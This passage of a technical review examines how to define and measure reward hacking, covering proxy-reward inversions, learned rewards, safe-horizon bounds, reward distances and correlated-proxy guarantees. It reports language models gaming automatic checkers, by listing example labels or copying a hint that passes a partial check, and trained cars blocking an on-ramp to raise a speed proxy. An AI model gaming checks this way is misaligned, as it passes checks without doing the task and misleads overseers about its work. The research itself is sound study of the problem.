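Fast washing cleans more plates but breaks some, and only the broad reward counts the breakage. If the robot has no fast setting, its policies differ only in how much slow washing they include. Both returns rise with the amount of washing, so the rewards are equivalent and the pair passes the test, even when the robot acts at random. If the robot has a fast setting, switching from slow to fast washing raises the narrow return and lowers the broad one, so the pair fails. Skalse and colleagues' claim that narrow and broad rewards are "invariably" hackable is therefore too strong,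 because whether a pair is hackable depends on what the agent can do.

Even a genuine conflict does not make the narrow reward a bad choice. A robot trained on the number of plates learns to wash fast, which is worth 0.9 per minute to the household. Slow washing would be slightly better, but having no robot would be worth 0. We could conclude that the narrow reward is dangerous only with further evidence that training will reach a seriously harmful policy.

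A hackable reward can also have the right optimum. Skalse and colleagues cite a result by Leike and colleagues (2018) that any desired behaviour is optimal under some reward function, and they adapt it to stationary policies. If the desired policy is deterministic, a reward of 1 for its action in each state and 0 for every other action is enough. But writing this reward requires knowing the right action in every state. Training that stops short of the optimum may also still pass through inversions.

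The argument still supports a more modest warning that a designer cannot assume a reward is harmless just because the task is narrow, especially if the agent can affect many things outside the task. The designer needs a separate reason to expect a good result, based on the available actions, the training method or the likely size of the losses.

### Learned rewards as aids to training

Designers often learn a reward from human judgements or demonstrations instead of writing it by hand. Skalse and colleagues argue that such rewards "are almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized", and they therefore advise validating the trained policies before deployment.

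The first half of their claim follows from the theorem with one mild extra premise. Learned rewards contain errors, and over all stochastic policies the pair passes only if these errors just rescale and shape the reward, or make it trivial. Errors from limited or noisy data will almost never do either.

The second half follows only if "safely" means "with a guarantee that the true return never falls". In a looser sense, people do optimise hackable rewards safely. Skalse and colleagues themselves observed in 2022 that practitioners had usually avoided hacking by taking some care. But *Verifier Errors in RLVR* cites a 2026 study of language models trained to infer a general rule from labelled examples. The models often just listed each example's label instead, and the automatic checker accepted these answers.

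The advice to validate policies is sound even without the theorem, because any imperfect reward is a reason to check the result by other means. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives a reason why that check must include information from outside training. A checker could give the same rewards in a world where every response it accepts is correct and in a world where some are wrong. Training would then produce the same responses, scores and parameter updates with the same probabilities in both worlds. An alarm based only on these records would go off equally often in each, so it could not detect hacks in the second world without raising false alarms in the first.

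Knowing that hacks exist does not solve the problem, because no one can tell from the records alone which accepted responses are wrong. No correction based only on the records is guaranteed to make hacks rarer without also reducing correct responses. The same records may fit two possible worlds, where the hacks in one are the correct responses in the other, so a correction that helps in one world does harm in the other. Someone who reads the responses and knows the subject can overcome this limit by adding new information about which responses are correct.

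The researchers tested such information on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The task was to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the check covered only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were right, so the model could pass the check by copying the hint. After ordinary training, 99.4 percent of the model's responses to test prompts passed the check, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

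The researchers then added audits that reveal whether an accepted response is correct. They used the results to make the audited hacks less likely, while adjusting each update so that, in theory, acceptance would keep rising at the same rate. Correctness reached 97.2 percent when they audited every accepted response and 95.2 percent when they audited about a quarter. The experiment was designed to make hacking easy, and the audits made no errors, so these figures do not predict results elsewhere. But they suggest that checks can be more useful during training than at the end, when a designer can only accept or reject the finished policy.

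Validation before deployment also has limits. If a policy causes an accident in one run out of a thousand, 1,000 independent validation runs have a 37 percent chance of containing no accidents. Repeated use also makes a validation score less reliable. A team that trains a hundred policies and deploys the one with the highest score is optimising that score, which makes it another proxy. Mistakes in the score can then favour the wrong policy, so the team needs fresh evidence to check the one it has chosen.

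## Measuring how far a pair fails

Over all stochastic policies, the strict test gives the same result for a proxy that is almost right and one that reverses every ranking. To choose between proxies, a designer needs to know how badly each one fails. Researchers have proposed measuring the size of the inversions, counting them, or comparing the trained policy with a reference policy.

### The size of the worst inversion

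The proxy gain is the rise in proxy return when an agent switches to the policy that the proxy wrongly prefers, and the true loss is the accompanying fall in true return. Skalse and colleagues suggested in 2022 that an inversion should count as evidence of hacking only if its true loss exceeds a tolerance ε.

For a cleaning robot that may choose rooms at random, with the true reward [1, 1, 1], the proxy [1, 1, 0.99] passes at ε = 0.01, while [−1, −1, −1] passes only at ε = 3 or more. The proxy [1, 1, 0] passes at ε = 1, because switching from the kitchen to a tiny chance of cleaning the attic raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward by almost 1, and no inversion lowers the true reward by more.

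*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses a two-sided version for transition models, in which two models are ε-exploitable if some inversion has both gaps larger than ε. Applied to rewards, this version ignores inversions in which the two policies' proxy values barely differ. With the proxy [1, 1, 0], switching from the kitchen to a 50 percent chance of cleaning the attic has a proxy gain of 0.5 and a true loss of 0.5. When the proxy gain is g, the true loss is at most 1 − g, so no inversion has both gaps larger than 0.5. The two-sided size is therefore 0.5, although the true loss alone can approach 1.

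The one-sided version is safer for judging a proxy, because an optimiser may follow even a very small proxy gain. The two-sided version also depends on the proxy's units. Returns under two transition models are on the same scale because the models share one reward function, but returns under two reward functions may not be. The proxy [−0.01, −0.01, −0.01] reverses every ranking of [1, 1, 1], but its proxy gain is never more than 0.03, so it passes the two-sided test at ε = 0.03 even though training on it can take the true return from 3 to 0. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* similarly warns that subtracting true returns from proxy returns makes sense only if both use the same scale.

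### The safe horizon

For transition models, the two-sided version leads to a guarantee. Let δ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next states. The *horizon* 1/(1−γ) is roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that no inversion exceeds ε on both sides as long as the horizon is at most

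H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, this gives H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11. So if the model's probabilities are off by at most one percentage point, an inversion can exceed 1 on both sides only when the agent's planning horizon is longer than 11 steps (γ ≈ 0.91).

The paper shows with a two-state example that the formula cannot be improved. The agent earns 1 per step until it leaves its starting state, and it can never go back. In one model, action 0 always keeps the agent in that state, and action 1 makes it leave with probability δ. In the other model, the two actions swap roles. With δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 11, always taking the safe action gives a return of 11, and always taking the risky one gives a return of 10. The safe action differs between the models, so a different policy is better in each, by exactly 1.

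Most pairs of models have smaller inversions than this worst case. The paper gives two exploitable examples with γ = 0.9, where the formula allows inversions of up to 8.79 and 8.52. The largest inversions in the policy sets examined were 0.66 and 4.35, respectively. Since no return in these examples can exceed 10, the bounds rule out very little.

### The same argument for rewards

The paper does not give a version of this guarantee for reward functions, but its proof carries over. Suppose two rewards differ by at most η for every state and action. As before, the two returns of any single policy then differ by at most B = η/(1−γ). Now take an inversion in which switching from π to π′ lowers the true return J₁ and raises the proxy return J₂. Adding the true loss and the proxy gain, and rearranging, gives

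[J₁(π) − J₁(π′)] + [J₂(π′) − J₂(π)] = [J₁(π) − J₂(π)] + [J₂(π′) − J₁(π′)] ≤ 2B.

Two numbers that add up to at most 2B cannot both exceed B. So no inversion can exceed η/(1−γ) on both sides.

With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1. An environment with one state and two actions reaches it when their true rewards are 0.51 and 0.50 and their proxy rewards are 0.50 and 0.51. Always taking the first action gives a true return of 51 and a proxy return of 50, and always taking the second gives the reverse.

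The inequality also means that the true loss alone must be less than 2B. A designer can therefore conclude that the true return has risen if the proxy return has risen by more than 2B, which is 2 in this example.

Errors in a transition model can do far more damage than errors in the rewards, because a wrong transition can make the agent lose every later reward, while a wrong reward affects one step at a time. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 allows an inversion of almost 50 on both sides if it is in the transition probabilities, compared with 1 if it is in the rewards. For a small error δ, the bound for transition models grows with the square of the horizon, from about 100δ at γ = 0.9 to 10,000δ at γ = 0.99.

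The bound for rewards has a weakness, because η depends on how the designer writes the proxy. In the two-state environment, the true reward (0, 3, 2, 2) and the proxy (0, 3, 2, 1) differ by at most 1, so the bound is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Adding 0.5 to every proxy reward doesn't change how policies rank or the gaps between their returns, but it halves the largest difference and so halves the bound to 1. The largest two-sided inversion is 0.75, which comes from switching from π11, with returns of 4.5 (true) and 3 (proxy), to a policy with a return of 3.75 under both.

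A more serious problem is that η is the largest error anywhere. *Correlated Proxies* rejects conditions of this kind because, in many realistic cases of hacking, the proxy is wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states. Suppose a proxy is perfect except for one action, which it overvalues by 50. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 5,000, however rarely the agent can take that action. But if no policy can take it more than once, any policy's proxy and true returns differ by at most 50.

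But an action that was rare in the past may not stay rare, because training favors actions that the proxy overvalues. In the traffic simulation from the same paper, the proxy is the average speed of the vehicles. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a motorway on-ramp, but the trained cars did, because blocking the ramp let the motorway traffic move faster.

### A distance between two orderings

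*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between rewards that do not depend on how the designer writes them. Computing a distance starts by removing potential shaping and any dependence on the next state beyond its average from each reward, since neither can affect the ordering of policies. Both rewards are then scaled to the same length, and the distance is how far apart they are. It is zero exactly when the two rewards order all policies identically.

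*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a version that runs from 0 to 1. A non-trivial reward is at distance 1 from its negative, whatever their scales, and at distance 0.5 from any constant. The proxy [−0.01, −0.01, −0.01] is therefore at distance 1, the maximum. For the two-state pair (0, 3, 2, 2) and (0, 3, 2, 1), the distance is about 0.19, which corresponds to an angle of 22° between the directions in which the two returns rise fastest.

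A small distance limits how much true return can be lost by switching to a policy with an equal or higher proxy return. The loss is at most U × (distance) × (best true return − worst true return), where U is a constant for the environment. This bound covers switches between policies with equal proxy return, which the strict test ignores. In the two-state pair, for example, π11 has the same proxy return as a policy whose true return is 1.5 lower. True returns range from 1 to 5, so this loss is 37.5 percent of the range.

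The worst possible loss also has a lower bound that grows with the distance. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that any other distance with both properties differs from theirs by at most constant factors. But calculating the distance exactly requires the true reward, so it is more useful for studying reward-learning methods than for checking a proxy whose true reward nobody can write down.

Karwowski and colleagues' method for stopping training early needs only an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Each training step moves the visit counts in some direction. If that direction is within 90° − θ of the proxy's, the step cannot lower the true return for any true reward within θ of the proxy. For the two-state pair, steps within 68° of the proxy's direction are safe. Training stops when it can no longer take such steps.

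Overestimating θ stops training sooner than necessary, while underestimating it removes the guarantee and can make the result as bad as training without any stopping rule. Estimating the visit counts can also take a lot of computation and be imprecise.

### How many pairs are inverted

Skalse and colleagues also suggested counting how many policies the proxy puts in the wrong order. In each of the cleaning robot's two failing examples, the proxy misorders only one of the 28 pairs of deterministic policies. Choosing the policy that the proxy prefers from that pair loses 1 unit of true reward when the true reward is [1, 1, 1] and the proxy is [1, 0, 0], and 0.5 when the true reward is [1, 1.5, 3] and the proxy is [1, 1, 1]. The count is the same for both examples, although the first loss is twice the second.

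The count also changes when the robot can act at random. Suppose we draw two policies by choosing each room's cleaning probability uniformly between 0 and 1. The table shows how often the two policies form an inversion, alongside the count for deterministic policies.

| True reward | Proxy | Inversions among deterministic policies | Inversions among random policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | 0 of 28 | 20% |
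| [1, 1.5, 3] | [1, 1, 1] | 1 of 28 | 14% |
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 0, 0] | 1 of 28 | 30% |

The first pair looks better than the second on deterministic policies and worse on random ones. The percentages are close to the angle between the two reward vectors divided by 180°, which gives 20, 14 and 30 percent for angles of 35°, 25° and 55°. The match would be exact if the differences between policies pointed equally often in every direction, and in that case counting inversions would give no information beyond the angle.

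However, training does not sample policies evenly. Suppose the robot's proxy is [1, 0, 0]. If training only ever adds rooms to the ones the robot already cleans, the true return never falls, so the inversion does no harm. If training instead moves the robot from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, the proxy return rises while the true return falls. Order matters too, since moving between the same two policies in the opposite direction does no harm. Skalse and colleagues point out that a probabilistic version of their definition seems to require assumptions about which policies training is likely to encounter.

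### Inversions along a training run

One way to avoid guessing a distribution is to fix the training method and look only at the policies it passes through. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* relaxes the definition this way for language models trained with an automatic checker. The paper gives a condition for when a run contains an inversion and explains why hacks can take over.

Hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses, so a growing share favours further growth. Learning from correct responses also affects this share. The changes that make correct responses more likely relative to rejected ones may also make hacks more likely relative to correct ones, which speeds up the growth. If those changes instead make hacks less likely relative to correct responses, and the effect is strong enough, the share of hacks shrinks.

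The loss also depends on the method of optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* calculates an example with five possible outputs, in which the proxy greatly overrates two rare, poor ones. Over all policies, an inversion can cost almost 0.82 of true reward. The paper then follows two methods from the same starting policy, which has a true reward of 0.31:

| Method | Highest true reward | True reward at the end | Loss from the peak |
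|---|---|---|---|
| gradually weakening a KL penalty | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| drawing more and more outputs and keeping the one the proxy scores highest | 0.68 | approaches 0.10 | approaches 0.58 |

Neither method reaches the worst inversion. The loss under the KL penalty is smaller partly because the calculation stops before the penalty is weakened further, which would lower the true reward more. Measuring along a training run is therefore more realistic than computing a worst case, but the result applies only to that method, starting point and amount of training.

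### Falling below a reference policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, a proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward under a reference (or base) policy. The proxy is hackable if an optimal policy for it has a lower true return than the reference policy.

The two-state pair shows how this definition can differ from the strict one. If the reference policy chooses every action with equal probability, it visits all four state-action pairs equally often, and the true reward (0, 3, 2, 2) and the proxy (0, 3, 2, 1) have a correlation of 0.92. The best policy under the proxy, π10, has a true return of 5, compared with 3.5 for the reference policy. The proxy is therefore not hackable by this definition, although the pair fails the strict test.

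A proxy can also pass the strict test but be hackable under the definition that uses a reference policy. With the true reward [1, 1, 1] and the proxy [1, 1, 0], the cleaning robot passes the strict test over its eight deterministic policies. Suppose the reference policy cleans each room with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Its true return is 2.7, and the correlation is 0.82. One of the proxy's optimal policies leaves the kitchen dirty and has a true return of 2, so the proxy is hackable. If the reference policy instead cleans each room with probability 0.5, the correlation is the same, but its true return is 1.5 and the proxy is not hackable. Whether a proxy is hackable can therefore depend on how good the reference policy is.

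The correlation also gives a lower limit on the improvement over the reference policy:

true gain/σ ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain/σ̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Each gain is the new policy's return minus the reference policy's, multiplied by 1−γ. The numbers σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference policy, and χ² measures how far the new policy's visit counts have moved from the reference policy's. The guarantee gets worse as the correlation weakens or χ² grows.

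In the two-state example, χ² is 1 for π10, and the formula guarantees that π10's true return is at least 1.2 higher than the reference policy's. The actual improvement is 1.5. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, published in April 2026, calculates the worst case over all true rewards with the same correlation, average and standard deviation under the reference policy. That calculation raises the guaranteed improvement to 1.43.

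Neither bound applies if the new policy does something that the reference policy never does.

How far a policy's true score falls below the reference policy's shows how severe the hacking is. In the traffic simulation, the reference policy had a true score of −2,280. Training on the proxy alone produced a policy that scored −57,380, while adding the best penalty on changes in visit counts produced one that scored −1,150. The proxy correlated positively with the true reward under the reference policy, but that correlation alone did not indicate how large the loss would be.

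Other reference points set different standards. Brown and colleagues (2020), cited by Skalse and colleagues, call a policy ε-value aligned if its true value in every state is close enough to the best possible. A policy can fail that standard and still do better than the no-agent baseline of Marklund and colleagues.
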